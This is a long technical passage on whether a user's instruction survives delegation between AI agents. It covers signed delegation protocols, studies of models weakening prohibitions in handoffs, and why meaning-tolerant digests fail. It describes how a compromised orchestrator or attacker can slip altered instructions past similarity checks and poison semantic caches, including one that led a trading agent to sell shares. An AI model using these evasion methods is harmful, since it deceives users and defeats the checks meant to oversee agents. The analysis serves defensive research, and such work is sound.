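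A record can also end up in the wrong token. Suppose the assistant is also booking a Lyon hotel for a colleague who may spend €250 a night. If it adds the traveller's €220 booking to the colleague's token, the signatures are still valid and the price looks authorised. Version 03 prohibits this but provides no way to detect it.

Everyone who handles the token can also read it. A hotel's agent that receives it can see that the traveller would pay €180. A commitment with a random value would have hidden this. A developer may remove the traveller's identity before forwarding a token, but then the root signature no longer verifies. Disclosing only selected parts is planned for a future version.

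Wyman (2026) raised another objection to HDP on the same W3C list, asking whether endorsing it in its original form would serve standards bodies' members or "benefit a single commercial actor". He said he would probably support a more general protocol with a typed, extensible payload. Dalugoda has since described the signing chain as reusable for other kinds of content, but the current format still has its own fixed scope fields.

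Version 03 sketches an arrangement that may be more useful than the separate token. Some systems already use capability certificates, which are signed permissions that one party passes to the next and that a service checks before acting. One such format, UCAN, has a field for signed information that grants no authority. The traveller's sentence and each agent's summary could go in that field, signed with the agents' existing keys. The hotel would then keep the whole chain for every request it received, and the orchestrator could not delete a certificate from the hotel's log. The hotel would still have no record of delegations that never led to a request.

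### When the traveller changes the instruction

If the traveller lowers the limit from €180 to €150 while the agents are working, the issuer creates a second HDP token with a new identifier, an empty chain and a `parent_token_id` that points to the first token. The root signature covers this link, so an auditor can follow the change. The scope carries over except where the issuer overrides it.

The new token is recorded as replacing the old one, but it does not stop agents from using the old one. Dalugoda writes that the earlier token remains a valid record, and that withdrawing an agent's authority is the access system's job. A hotel agent still working from the first token could therefore book at €180 after the traveller had lowered the limit. An auditor would know that something had gone wrong because the old token would contain a hop timed after the new token was issued.

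The link is ambiguous because HDP uses the same field when a second person approves a task. A manager's approval of the Lyon trip could therefore look like the traveller's own amendment. Dalugoda calls this a known weakness and plans to add a signed label. Until then, the application has to keep separate evidence of what each link means.

A reply such as "make it 150" means little without the traveller's earlier sentence. A model could merge the two into one instruction, but the issuer would then be signing a rewrite in the new token's `intent` field, which is meant for the traveller's words. It would be safer to put the reply in that field unaltered and require auditors to read it with the earlier sentence, or to show the traveller the merged text before the issuer signs it.

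### The Intent Provenance Protocol

*Intent Provenance Protocol (IPP)* (Haberkamp, 2026), another individual Internet-Draft, requires agents to stop using revoked tokens. The current version, 01, is dated 2 July. Each token names a revocation registry, a service that lists withdrawn tokens. Agents must check it at a set interval, five seconds by default, and should check again immediately before a high-stakes action such as a large payment. Revoking a token also revokes every token derived from it. So the traveller could cancel the €180 token, issue one for €150 and expect the hotel agent to stop using the old one within seconds.

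The drawback is that agents must stop if they cannot reach the registry, unless the token grants a grace period. A registry failure could halt a valid booking, and a long grace period would let an agent keep using a token that the traveller had already revoked.

IPP tokens restrict what agents may do. An orchestrator gives the hotel agent a derived token, which must satisfy a narrowing rule. The derived token may not expire later than its parent, and it must allow fewer further levels of delegation. Its domain, resources and numerical limits must fall within the parent's, and it must include every prohibition in the parent. The receiving agent must check this for itself and refuse any request outside its token, even one from the agent that delegated the task.

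For the Lyon booking, the traveller's software might set a maximum transaction of €360 for the two nights and prohibit payment with the company card. Text C would then do less harm, because the orchestrator could not derive a token with a limit of €3600. The card ban would still apply under text B. Some of the meaning would still be lost, because one night at €300 is within the €360 limit and "refundable" has no standard field.

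These protections depend on the structured fields. Haberkamp treats the natural-language field as information only and does not specify how the sentence is translated into the structured fields. In one example from the draft, a finance chief asks an assistant to optimise cash positions and move idle balances above ten million dollars into short-term treasuries. The sample token, which appears to be for this request, has the text "Optimize cash positions across subsidiaries". It includes the ten million as a numerical limit, but nothing in it requires short-term treasuries, so the signature would protect an instruction that had already lost a condition.

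Unlike HDP, IPP has each agent sign its own action records, but two parts of its format do not seem to work as written. The token's signature covers every other field, including the list of action records, and an agent must add a record before it acts, so adding the first record would invalidate the signature, much as adding the first hop did in HDP's original text. Haberkamp also describes the records as cryptographically linked, but the record format has no reference to the previous record and doesn't require a signature to cover earlier ones, so someone might be able to remove a record unnoticed.

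The most contentious part is the genesis seal, a block in every token that identifies the version of the specification and names Amanda Haberkamp as the protocol's author. It carries a signature from a key she says she used once. Dalugoda objects that the seal ties every organisation's tokens to an outside party's key, even when the organisation runs its own system. Version 01 keeps the seal and requires implementations to reject tokens without a valid one. It also makes Haberkamp personally the steward of the vocabulary of domains, a role she had given to her company, KH Sovereign, in March.

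The seal does little to secure an instruction. It is the same in every token and passes unchanged from parent token to child token, so anyone can copy it from a genuine token into a false one. The traveller's signature is what matters in a dispute about Lyon.

### Agentic JWT

The purpose of Agentic JWT is narrower than its use of the word "intent" suggests. A JSON Web Token (JWT) is a common format for signed statements that a program presents to gain access to a service. Goswami (2025) observed in *Agentic JWT* that several agents in one program often share the same token, so a service cannot tell the hotel search agent from the payment agent.

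*Secure Intent Protocol* (Goswami, draft of June 2026) proposes an agent checksum, a digest of an agent's standing instructions, tools and model settings. The operator registers the checksum with an authorisation server. While the agent runs, a small library recomputes it and requests an intent token, which the server issues only if the checksums match. The draft recommends that these tokens last five minutes. The server can also check that the agent is at the right step of a registered workflow and that earlier steps, including any human approval, are complete.

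The request for an intent token has fields for the agent, its checksum, the workflow step and the requested permissions, but none for the user's sentence. "Intent" here means a workflow registered in advance, such as "search, get approval, book". Like Nelson's check on the operator's instructions, Agentic JWT therefore can't detect a rewrite of the user's sentence, and the hotel agent would get its token even if the orchestrator had given it text B or text C. The design could still stop the search agent from posing as the payment agent, and it would detect changes to either agent's standing instructions.

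The design depends heavily on the library, which runs in the same process as the agents it checks and also reports which workflow steps are complete. Goswami assumes that nobody can tamper with it and offers hardware attestation as an option. His prototype blocked every attack request he tried, but he devised both the attacks and the defence, and he leaves a full evaluation to later work.

### How many agents sign anything?

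Few deployed agents seem to sign even their requests. Citing the *2025 AI Agent Index*, a survey by Casper and colleagues, Dalugoda reports that only one of 30 agent systems, ChatGPT Agent, did so. That count may well be out of date. A signed request is also simpler than a delegation token, since it shows the hotel's website which agent sent it but not what the traveller asked for.

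## How much do models change an instruction when they pass it on?

Measured losses range from almost nothing to almost everything, depending mainly on what the experimenters ask the models to do with the text. A strong model can repeat a detailed brief over six hops with hardly any loss, but when models summarise for the next agent, they often weaken a condition that should have stopped that agent. Nobody seems to have published how often ordinary assistants drop or alter a condition of an ordinary request at each hop, which is the rate that matters most for the Lyon booking.

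### Repeating a brief in full

In *Faithful, Not Corrective*, Zeng (2026) directly tested how repetition changes an instruction. A program generated work briefs, each containing twelve invented facts such as quantities, deadlines and prohibitions. The first model reissued the whole brief, and each later model saw only the previous message. Another model then answered twelve questions from each message, and a program compared the answers with the original facts. No model could fill a gap from general knowledge because the facts were invented.

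With a strong commercial model and 100 briefs, at least 97.3% of the answers were still correct after six hops in each of five message formats. Most of the loss came at the first hop, when the model converted the brief into the required format, except in free prose, which drifted slowly, by 0.4 percentage points over the six hops. When Zeng also told the model to convey every fact and keep numbers, names and codes verbatim, it lost nothing.

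A small model with 1.5 billion parameters did much worse, with 61% to 82% correct after six hops, depending on the format. Developers often use small models for routine handovers to save money. Zeng also planted a wrong name in the small model's messages after the third hop, and the name was still there at the sixth in 83% to 100% of chains. If one agent turned €180 into €1800, later agents would probably pass the error on, although the test used names, not prices.

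Zeng contrasts these results with a delegation study in which accuracy fell from 90.7% to 22.5% over five stages. Zeng attributes the difference to the task, since the agents in that study had to transform the content, whereas the strong model only had to repeat it. That seems plausible, but Zeng did not test it by having the strong model transform the briefs.

Zeng's strong model did not lose a constant share of information at each hop, although practitioners sometimes assume a constant loss. *The Telephone Game in Your Agent Pipeline*, a blog post on tianpan.co, assumes that each hop keeps 90% of the relevant information, which would leave 59% after five hops. The post is more useful for the measurement it proposes, which is to list the conditions in the original request and check which of them each agent received.

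### Summarising for the next agent

Agents usually pass on a summary or a subtask, so Zeng's strong model is probably close to a best case. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, studied what happens to a condition that should block an action when one model hands work to another. In one task, somebody wants to send a vendor summary before a deadline, but sending it requires a security approval that nobody has given. One model reads the full record and correctly flags the missing approval. A second writes the handoff, and a third chooses an action after seeing the handoff but not the full policy. In one case the handoff still mentioned the approval but called it a formality, and the third model asked to send the summary.

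The main experiment had 1,296 runs with six model configurations. Handoffs that carried the condition forward directly preserved it every time. In a separate comparison of summaries, with 48 runs of each type, the results were:

| Type of handoff | Condition weakened or lost | Forbidden action chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Condition passed on directly | 0% | 0% |
| Light summary | 25.0% | 0% |
| Normal handoff | 100% | 54.2% |
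| Compressed handoff | 100% | 83.3% |
| Aggressive compression | 100% | 79.2% |

These figures do not measure how often models weaken or lose conditions in ordinary use. The two most compressed types simulated more hops and also framed delivery as something everyone had agreed on, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of extra hops from that of the framing. The last agent also had instructions to trust the handoff and not to treat mere caveats as obstacles. The share of weakened or lost conditions varied widely between models. Averaged over all setups in the main experiment, it ranged from 16.2% for one Qwen model to 70.4% for a DeepSeek model. In a smaller follow-up, it was 2.9% for GPT-5.4.

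A damaged handoff does not always lead to a bad action, as the light summaries show. When Sun and colleagues gave the last agent the same damaged handoffs but told it to check for authorisation, forbidden actions fell from 85.2% to 1.6%. Counting wrong bookings would therefore miss many unfaithful rewrites.

How a summary states a condition also matters. In another comparison, adding a plain statement that the condition blocked the action cut the rate of forbidden actions from 81.2% to zero. Adding only the fact that an approval was missing cut it to 73.4%. A summary of the Lyon instruction could mention the company card without making clear that the agent must not use it.

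*Facts Without Rules* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) compares how well summaries preserve facts and restrictions on their use. Its 36 scenarios contain facts that the next agent needs, such as times and names, and restrictions such as "do not mention the appointment". A judge model scored each item 1 if preserved, 0.75 if paraphrased, 0.35 if weakened and 0 if absent. Restrictions averaged about 0.80 in summaries with no length limit and 0.57 in summaries of at most 25 words, while facts stayed near 1.

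A summary that faithfully paraphrased every restriction would score 0.75, so the score of 0.80 doesn't mean that one restriction in five was lost, and those summaries may have made no harmful changes. But the short summaries' score of 0.57 means that they weakened or dropped between 24% and 66% of the restrictions.

Some of this loss may be avoidable. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) reports that, across six models, most of the loss came from summarising earlier summaries, and that writing each summary from the original record removed that loss. The agents in that study were passing on knowledge they had worked out themselves, which is a different task from relaying an instruction. Still, the result is a reason to let every agent in the Lyon chain see the traveller's sentence.

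Information can also be lost without any rewriting. In field data from *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window* (2026), 98 of 554 worker agents passed on nothing, and in a separate evaluation the software cut off 34% of results. These figures appear to concern findings and tool output, and they do not measure how often the final answer was worse as a result.

### Repeated translation and the telephone game

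*LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025), part of an older line of experiments, put texts through repeated machine translation, and some chains used several languages and several models. The texts became more distorted as the chain went on. Less random output and more restrictive prompts reduced the distortion but did not eliminate it.

*The PIMMUR Principles* (2025), which repeated a telephone game with 20 texts and 15 transmissions, warns that telling agents to relay a message "as accurately as possible" may inflate how much of it survives. The same caution applies to Zeng's results, since an orchestrator splitting up a hotel booking may not be told to relay anything accurately.

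These experiments support the general claim that repeated rewriting can distort a text, but they help little in estimating the risk to an instruction. Fifteen transmissions are more than most tasks need. *The PIMMUR Principles* also scored fidelity by the similarity of whole texts, so text C would score very high despite its extra zero.

### Prohibitions, exceptions, quantities and units

The evidence of selective loss is strongest for prohibitions. In Salle and colleagues' coding sessions, summaries dropped prohibitions about six times as often as statements of what to build. The short summaries of Wang, Goyal and colleagues were also more likely to lose restrictions than facts. Prohibitions don't seem inherently hard to pass on, though, because Zeng's briefs included them and the strong model kept nearly everything. Models seem to drop prohibitions when they have to choose what to keep.

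Prohibitions that survive being passed on work better when they are clearly worded. When sensitive information came with a vague note such as "use discretion", agents disclosed the information in 73% of cases with GPT-5-mini and 50% with a DeepSeek model. With explicit restrictions, the rate was below 15% for all three models that Wang, Goyal and colleagues tested. The traveller's "do not pay with the company card" is therefore better wording than "ideally not the company card".

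There is less evidence on exceptions. Sun and colleagues describe a handoff that turned an expired exception into a precedent for going ahead, but they offer it as an example, not a rate. They do report how often multi-hop compression removed parts of a blocking condition. The handoffs lost the permitted alternative in 54.2% of runs, the fact that approval was missing in 73.6%, and the statement that the action had to stop in 86.1%. They also lost the name of whoever could give approval in 88.9%, but that figure is less certain because a panel of model judges agreed with the scoring program on this point only 65% of the time.

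Quantities probably survive better, since times and similar facts did well even in very short summaries. But Zeng's headline figures pool quantities with the other facts, and none of these experiments gives a separate rate for price limits or units. A summary that shortened "at most €180 a night" to "budget €180" would keep the number but lose the unit, and an agent might then look for a hotel that costs €180 for the whole stay.

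### How much of the loss comes from relaying?

A fall in accuracy after delegation does not show that an agent garbled the task. *Same Context, Different Agents* (Sourati, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 1,514 data-analysis tasks, both as single agents and with orchestration. With orchestration, a planner split up the question, specialists worked on the parts, and a verifier accepted their results or sent them back. Orchestration raised accuracy by 23 points for two models that often answered without looking at the data, but lowered it by five points for the three strongest models, Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

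Those five points are a net loss. With orchestration, the strongest models lost 11.4 points on questions they had got right alone and gained 6.4 on others. Multiple-choice checks of claims accounted for 3.4 of the points lost, because the orchestrated system dropped correct options or swapped them for wrong ones. Opus 5.5 found 88% of the correct options when working alone but 76% with orchestration, and Astra fell from 87% to 72%.

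The 3.4 points are 30% of the gross loss, but nobody yet knows how many came from relaying. An option could have been lost when the planner wrote a subtask, when a specialist condensed its findings, when the verifier rejected good evidence or when a last model wrote up the answer. The verifier approved 87% of the strongest models' wrong answers, and with Astra it rejected so much usable evidence that the planner gave no answer on 15.5% of the tasks in one benchmark. Another 4.1 points were wrong values in runs that had reached every source they needed, and badly worded subtasks could have caused some of those too. The 3.4 points therefore don't measure relay loss or set an upper limit on it. Researchers could get a better estimate by quoting the full question to every specialist and measuring how much of the loss disappears.

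The book look-ups by Stojanovska and colleagues come closer to isolating the effect of the handover, because the model and search tool were the same with and without delegation. On books from 2026, GPT-5 answered 91% of questions correctly alone and 60% when it had to delegate. Wrong details in the delegated prompts explain part of the drop, but the orchestrator also could not see when a sub-agent had failed to open a web page, so it was less able to try another source.

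### When the user changes the instruction

Suppose the traveller lowers the limit from €180 to €150 halfway through the search. Prompts written after that should say €150, even though the first message said €180. An experiment that scored every text against the first message would mark €150 as wrong and €180 as correct. A booking service that kept only the first digest would make the same mistake.

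In *When Users Change Their Minds*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) turned tasks with known answers into conversations in which a simulated user replaced some requirements and withdrew others. Eight models fully solved between 58% and 64% of 125 tasks when they received the final request in a single message, and between 18% and 26% in the hardest conversations.

To check whether the length of the conversation caused some of that drop, the researchers also ran conversations of the same length in which the user changed nothing. The average score was 0.778 for a single message, 0.734 for a long conversation without changes and 0.469 for one with changes, so length alone explains little of the drop. No agent handed the task to another in these tests, but a chain of agents could also keep following requirements that the user has dropped.

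Summarising the conversation did not reliably help. On a set of medium difficulty, two systems that compress the history scored 0.354 and 0.392, against 0.367 with the full conversation. A summary can keep both €180 and €150 without showing which applies. A separate model that listed only the current requirements raised the score to 0.467. Supplying the correct final requirements alongside the conversation raised it to 0.549, still below the 0.778 for a single message. Losing track of the current requirements therefore explains only part of the loss.

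For the Lyon booking, a record of the traveller's messages can show whether the traveller or the chain changed the limit. If €150 first appears in an agent's prompt rather than in one of those messages, the chain changed it. This works only when the traveller states the change. In *Beyond Oracle Communication*, Zhang, Chao and colleagues (2026) simulate users who change their goals without fully announcing it, sometimes because an agent's question made them reconsider. An assistant might ask whether the hotel should be near the station, and the traveller might decide that this matters more than the price but reply only "yes". The record would not show the new priority until the agent asked about it, and in this benchmark each question uses up some of the user's limited patience.

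### False alarms from exact matching

Suppose a booking service raises an alarm whenever the text it receives differs from the traveller's instruction. It checks 1,000 single handovers, and models have rewritten 900 of them. The 90% is assumed, but probably not extreme, since GPT-5 stated the medium in up to 98% of its prompts about older books when it had to delegate. Suppose also, purely for illustration, that 5% of the rewrites contain a request or permission the traveller did not want.

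The service then raises 900 alarms. It catches all 45 harmful rewrites, but the other 855 alarms, or 95%, are false. A person who spent half a minute on each alarm would need seven and a half hours to check them all.

In general, if models rewrite a share p of N handovers and a share h of those rewrites does harm, the service raises Np alarms and Np(1 − h) of them are false. The false share is therefore 1 − h, whatever the value of p. With 900 rewrites, different harm rates give:

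| Assumed harm rate | Real alarms | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 | 891 |
| 5% | 45 | 855 |
| 25% | 225 | 675 |
| 50% | 450 | 450 |

Most alarms are false as long as fewer than half of the rewrites do harm. Longer chains change the proportion of false alarms somewhat. Under the same assumptions, each hop has a 4.5% chance of introducing a harmful change, so after five hops about 21% of texts contain at least one (1 − 0.955⁵), provided that the errors are independent and no later agent repairs them. Almost every text will have changed by then, so 1,000 bookings would produce about 1,000 alarms, about 794 of them false. If most of the damage happens at the first hop, as with Zeng's strong model, there would be fewer real alarms.

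The harm rate is the weakest part of this calculation, and it can shift sharply with the subject. The details that GPT-5 added to the book look-ups were mostly right for older books and mostly wrong for new ones. A service that estimated its harm rate from familiar hotels could be badly wrong about a new hotel. If the service checked only a random tenth of the alarms to save time, it would find just four or five of the 45 harmful rewrites at a 5% harm rate. It would need some way, perhaps automatic, to choose which alarms to check.

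## Could a digest survive paraphrase but not a change of meaning?

Probably not, at least with any method known today. Digests that tolerate rewording exist, but they also tolerate many changes of meaning, and an attacker who wants a false match can often produce one. The ideal would be a function D with this property:

`D(x) = D(y)` exactly when x and y ask for and permit the same things

D would give the traveller's sentence and text A the same value, and give texts B and C different ones. A booking service could then store the sentence's value, which is only a few bytes, and check any rewrite against it without seeing the sentence itself.

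Such a function is logically possible. If a program could reduce every instruction to one standard statement of its meaning, an ordinary hash of that statement would serve as D. But writing that program would require solving the whole problem first, and D has to process each text alone, while a classifier can compare two texts. Whether two requests count as the same also depends on which tools the receiving agent has. Engineers have therefore tried the easier approach of measuring how similar two texts are and deriving a short code from that.

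### From text to bits

An embedding model, or encoder, turns a text into a vector, which is a list of numbers, often several hundred long. Training makes the vectors of texts with related meanings point in similar directions, so programmers use the angle θ between two vectors to estimate how far apart the texts are in meaning. They usually work with the cosine of θ, which is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. According to *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025), this kind of similarity mostly reflects topic and leaves out information such as negation.

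Locality-sensitive hashing then turns the vector into bits. Charikar's *Similarity Estimation Techniques from Rounding Algorithms* defines it as a family of hash functions in which a randomly chosen function gives two objects the same value with a probability equal to their similarity. With ordinary hash functions such as SHA-256, similar inputs are no more likely to share a value than dissimilar ones.

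For vectors, the usual method is to draw random hyperplanes. In two dimensions a hyperplane is just a line through the origin, and the bit records which side of the line the vector is on. The line separates two vectors only if it falls in the angle between them, which happens with probability θ/π (with θ in radians). The same holds in higher dimensions. With m independent hyperplanes:

`P(one bit agrees) = 1 − θ/π`

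`P(all m bits agree) = (1 − θ/π)^m`

Suppose that a faithful paraphrase of an instruction is 15° from it and a negated version is 10° from it. Those angles are assumptions, but *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) reports a similar pair of measurements for a long sentence saying that funding "may be available". Adding "very well" after "may" gave a cosine of 0.96 with the original, or about 16.3°, while negating the sentence gave 0.98, or about 11.5°.

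| Change to the text | Angle | 8 bits all agree | 64 bits all agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful paraphrase (assumed) | 15° | 50% | 0.4% |
| Negation (assumed) | 10° | 63% | 2.6% |
| Two mild words added (measured) | 16.3° | 47% | 0.2% |
| Negation (measured) | 11.5° | 59% | 1.5% |

In both pairs, the negated text is more likely to match than the harmless paraphrase. A longer code doesn't help, because the paraphrase's chance of matching falls faster than the negation's as bits are added. With the assumed angles, the negation is 1.3 times as likely to match as the paraphrase at 8 bits and almost seven times as likely at 64.

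A designer could instead accept codes that nearly match. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Semantic Narrowing*, do this for watermarks, hidden statistical marks that show where a text came from. In one of their examples, two consecutive sentences pass if at least six of eight bits agree. Applied to the assumed angles, that rule would accept 98% of the paraphrases, but also 99% of the negations and 14% of texts at a right angle to the original. A watermark can tolerate such errors because the detector adds up evidence over many sentences. Sun, Zhao and colleagues even see an advantage in letting sentences with different meanings share a code, since this leaves the model more freedom in what it writes.

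The 50% figure for paraphrases at 8 bits seems realistic. *SemStamp* (2023), an earlier watermark, used an encoder chosen for its robustness to paraphrase and measured how many paraphrased sentences kept their whole code. The share was 72.0% with 3 bits, 50.8% with 8 and 33.5% with 16. If every paraphrase lay at the same angle to its original, the 16-bit figure would be about 26%, so the real angles probably vary considerably. SemStamp used 3 bits, which allow only eight codes, so an unrelated sentence would match about one time in eight.

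All these probabilities come from the random choice of hyperplanes. Once a system has fixed its hyperplanes, a given pair of texts either always matches or never does. If the Lyon instruction shared a code with its negation, it would do so for every traveller who used that wording.

### When the harmful edit is the smaller one

Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, audited a guard in a working agent system that was supposed to raise an alarm when a rewrite changed an instruction's meaning. The guard compared the embeddings of the instruction and the rewrite, and raised an alarm if their cosine fell below 0.60. It caught none of 56 rewrites that changed the meaning, whose cosines ranged from 0.832 to 0.9997. It also accepted all 15 faithful rewrites, with cosines from 0.869 to 0.993. Replacing "withhold the study drug" with "administer the study drug" left the cosine at 0.9608,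 an angle of about 16°.

A stricter threshold would not have made the guard work, because the ranges for harmful and faithful rewrites overlap almost completely. The closest harmful rewrite was about 1.4° from its original, and the closest faithful one was about 6.8° away. With 64 random hyperplanes, the harmful rewrite would keep its whole code about 60% of the time and the faithful one about 9%.

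Frias measured how often the guard's score placed a harmful rewrite further from the original than a faithful one, where guessing would give 50%. For dropped constraints, as in text B of the Lyon booking, the figures were 48% and 47% in two sets of examples, so the score was no better than guessing. For changed quantities and units, as in text C, they were 16% and 7%, which means the score usually placed the harmful rewrite closer to the original than the faithful one.

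Frias attributes this to how people and models write. Reversing an instruction usually takes a word or two, whereas a faithful rewrite may replace nearly every word, and the score follows wording more closely than meaning. When Frias compared reversals and paraphrases that had the same number of words in common with the original, the reversals moved the embedding further in 29 of 36 comparisons, and the two best encoders separated the groups fairly well. So embeddings contain some information about negation, but a booking service can't rely on it because an orchestrator's paraphrases won't keep a fixed share of the traveller's words.

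The audit covers one deployed system and small sets of examples labelled by one person. Other researchers have described the same difficulty. *Training for Compositional Sensitivity Reduces Dense Retrieval Generalization* (2026) uses the term "identity-sensitive matching" for tasks where a match must express the same proposition, though the wording may differ. It lists edits that such a matcher must reject, including negating a statement, swapping who does what to whom, and moving an adjective to a different noun. It also reports that training an encoder to notice such edits makes it generalise less well as a search tool.

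### Chains of small changes

A better encoder would reduce these errors, but it would not remove the more basic mismatch between equality, which is transitive, and similarity within a threshold, which is not. If D(x) = D(y) and D(y) = D(z), then D(x) = D(z), but two texts can each lie within 15° of a third and still be 30° apart.

Suppose D must give the same value to any two texts that are similar enough to count as paraphrases. Now take a chain in which each phrase would pass as a paraphrase of the one before:

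1. "a refundable room"
2. "a room with free cancellation"
3. "a room with flexible cancellation"
4. "a room on a flexible rate"
5. "a room at a flexible price"

If D accepts each step, the first and last phrases share a digest, even though an agent could satisfy the last one with a non-refundable room. To prevent this, D must change somewhere along the chain, which gives different digests to two phrases it was supposed to treat as equivalent. In general, for any chain x₀, x₁, …, xₙ of acceptable steps, either D(x₀) = D(xₙ), however different those two texts are, or D rejects an acceptable step.

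With random hyperplanes, the break comes wherever a hyperplane happens to pass. *Distortion-Free Semantic Watermarks for Black-Box Generative Models* (2026) gives a definition of the bits most at risk. If z is the text's vector, scaled to length one, and r₁, …, r_M are vectors of length one at right angles to the M hyperplanes, these bits are:

`J(z) = { j : |⟨r_j, z⟩| ≤ δ }`

The expression ⟨r_j, z⟩ is the signed distance from the text's vector z to hyperplane j, so J(z) contains the hyperplanes within δ of z. A slight rewording can flip any of their bits. The paper also defines a tolerant comparison that allows only these bits to differ. This makes the cutoff less abrupt, but the value of δ becomes the arbitrary choice, and the comparison no longer tests whether two digests are equal.

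Giving up equality avoids the transitivity problem. The service can compare every rewrite with the traveller's original code, so accepting the fourth phrase does not force it to accept the last. It should not compare each text only with the one from the previous hop, because if every hop may move the text by 15°, six hops could move it by 90°, as far as an unrelated text. But even a strict limit measured from the original will let through a change of meaning that lies closer to the original than an ordinary paraphrase does.

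Part of the difficulty is that some instructions are vague. Limits of €180 and €181 are different, so an exact digest of the number correctly distinguishes them. But "near the station" has no exact boundary, and two careful readers could disagree about whether "a short walk from the station" permits the same hotels. The "exactly when" in the definition of D requires someone to have already settled such cases.

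### False matches on purpose

So far we have assumed that nobody is trying to deceive the check. Ordinary digests resist deliberate collisions partly because changing one character produces a digest that looks unrelated to the last, so an attacker can't tell whether the change helped. A digest that tolerates paraphrase can't offer this protection, because it must give similar texts similar vectors. An attacker can alter a few words, see whether the vector has moved towards the target, and repeat.

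A code long enough to resist guessing would also reject almost every faithful rewrite. An 8-bit code has only 256 values, so an attacker could expect to match it after trying a few hundred unrelated texts. If the code were 256 bits, as long as a SHA-256 digest, a paraphrase at 15° would keep the whole code about twice in ten billion tries.

A semantic cache stores a language model's answers and reuses one when a new question looks similar enough to an old one, instead of running the model again. Some caches measure similarity by cosine and others by hyperplane codes. In *From Similarity to Vulnerability*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) treat both methods as tolerant hashes and argue that the tolerance that makes a cache useful conflicts with collision resistance. They generated malicious prompts that the cache would match to other users' harmless questions, so that those users would receive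 the attacker's stored answer.

The attack succeeded for 86.9% of the questions against a cosine cache and 85.8% against hyperplane codes, while ordinary use produced no such matches. It succeeded for 80.6% against Amazon's caching service and 88.3% against Microsoft's. The attackers did not need to know which encoder the cache used, because prompts built with one public encoder still worked against another in 50% to 87% of cases. In a demonstration with a trading agent, a user asked about market news and ended up with an order to sell shares.

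Mixing a secret value into each question before computing its vector lowered the attack's success rate by at most 21 percentage points for the cosine cache and 11 for the hyperplane codes. A random value completely hides the text behind an ordinary digest, but a tolerant digest must still match similar texts whatever the secret is. A separate cache for each user would stop one user from poisoning another's answers, but it would not help the traveller, whose compromised agent is already inside the chain.

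*LaCache* (2026) reports a defence that cut the success rate of one type of cache attack to zero while adding little delay. A cache can also always fall back safely by ignoring its stored answers and running the model. But a booking service that stops relying on its tolerant digest has to go back to comparing the texts or asking the traveller.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues also derive a limit that applies without any attacker:

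`P(wrong | match) ≥ 1 − P(right) / P(match)`

Suppose 60% of the rewrites reaching a booking service are faithful, but the digest accepts 80% of all the rewrites. Then at least a quarter of the accepted rewrites are unfaithful, even if the digest never rejects a faithful one.

Image hashing has a longer record of such attacks. A perceptual hash gives a picture and its resized or slightly edited copies the same or a similar code, and services use such hashes to find known images of child sexual abuse. *Adversarial collision attacks on image hashing functions* (2020) explains that this robustness makes them vulnerable to second-preimage attacks, in which someone alters one image until its code matches another's. In *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing* (2021), researchers forced collisions in Apple's NeuralHash for about 90% of the images they tried. Some collisions occur without an attacker.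 *Exploiting and Defending Against the Approximate Linearity of Apple's NeuralHash* (2022) mentions pairs that people found among unmodified public pictures.

Attackers can also do the reverse and change a picture's code while leaving its appearance almost the same. *Perceptual Hash Inversion Attacks on Image-Based Sexual Abuse Removal Tools* (2024) lists attacks of both kinds on NeuralHash and two other widely used functions, PhotoDNA and PDQ. For instructions, the equivalent would be a faithful rewrite worded so that the check rejects it. An agent could use this to block a valid booking, which is a nuisance but less harmful than a false match.

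### Property-preserving hash functions

Property-preserving hash functions are a rigorous way to tolerate some differences between inputs. Such a function compresses x and y separately into short values h(x) and h(y), and a second procedure uses only those values to determine whether some property P(x, y) holds. The two values don't have to be equal for P to hold, so the transitivity argument doesn't apply.

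*Adversarially Robust Property-Preserving Hash Functions* (Boyle, LaVigne and Vaikuntanathan, 2019) introduced a version that must withstand attackers. *Robust Property-Preserving Hash Functions for Hamming Distance and More* (Fleischhacker and Simkin) explains that, unlike locality-sensitive hashing, this version must give the right answer even if someone chooses x and y after seeing h. A booking service would want this guarantee because a compromised orchestrator can study the digest before it writes its paraphrase.

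The known constructions cover only simple properties. Most concern Hamming distance, the number of positions at which two strings of equal length differ. Boyle and colleagues handled a version with a gap, where the function must be right for pairs that are very close or very far apart but may give any answer in between. Fleischhacker and Simkin removed the gap, so that the function decides whether the distance is below a threshold t. In *Property-Preserving Hash Functions from Standard Assumptions* (2021), Fleischhacker, Larsen and Simkin built a function for the same property whose security rests on standard assumptions about lattice problems. They also proved that its output is not much longer than necessary.

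*Property-Preserving Hashing for $\ell_1$-Distance Predicates* (2025) extends the method to $\ell_1$ distance, which adds up the differences between two lists of numbers. The construction handles only an asymmetric form of this distance and protects against only one of the two kinds of error. The paper leaves ordinary straight-line distance and a digest that provably hides the input to future work.

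None of these properties is close to "asks for the same thing". In the usual encoding, the digits 1 and 9 differ in a single bit, so changing the traveller's limit from €180 to €980 gives a Hamming distance of one. Text A, the faithful rewrite, differs in length from the original and would differ in many bits in any padded comparison. A function that provably tolerated a few changed bits would therefore approve the €980 limit and reject Text A.

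A designer could apply such a function to an instruction's hyperplane code instead of its characters. An attacker then could not make the function give a wrong result for how many bits differ between the original instruction's code and another's. But this guarantee would not stop the attacker from searching for a harmful sentence whose code really is close to the original's, as in the cache attacks.

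Hashes for richer properties might be possible, but Boyle and colleagues show that there are limits. They connect the problem to communication complexity, the study of how much information two parties must exchange to answer a question about their inputs. If the parties could not decide a property by each sending one short message, no pair of short digests can decide it either. Nobody seems to have worked out how much information the parties would have to exchange to decide whether two instructions ask for the same thing, and it is hard to see how anyone could without a precise definition of "the same thing".

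### Cluster-based keys for agents' actions

*Semantic Behavioral Watermarking* (Ji, Wan and colleagues, October 2026) describes a design that comes close to a tolerant digest for agents. It is meant to let an agent's owner prove that a record of tool choices came from that agent. Earlier watermarks of this kind depended on each tool's exact name, so renaming the tools destroyed the mark. Ji and colleagues instead sorted 2,128 tools into 100 clusters by the similarity of their embedded names and descriptions, and tied the mark to each tool's cluster.

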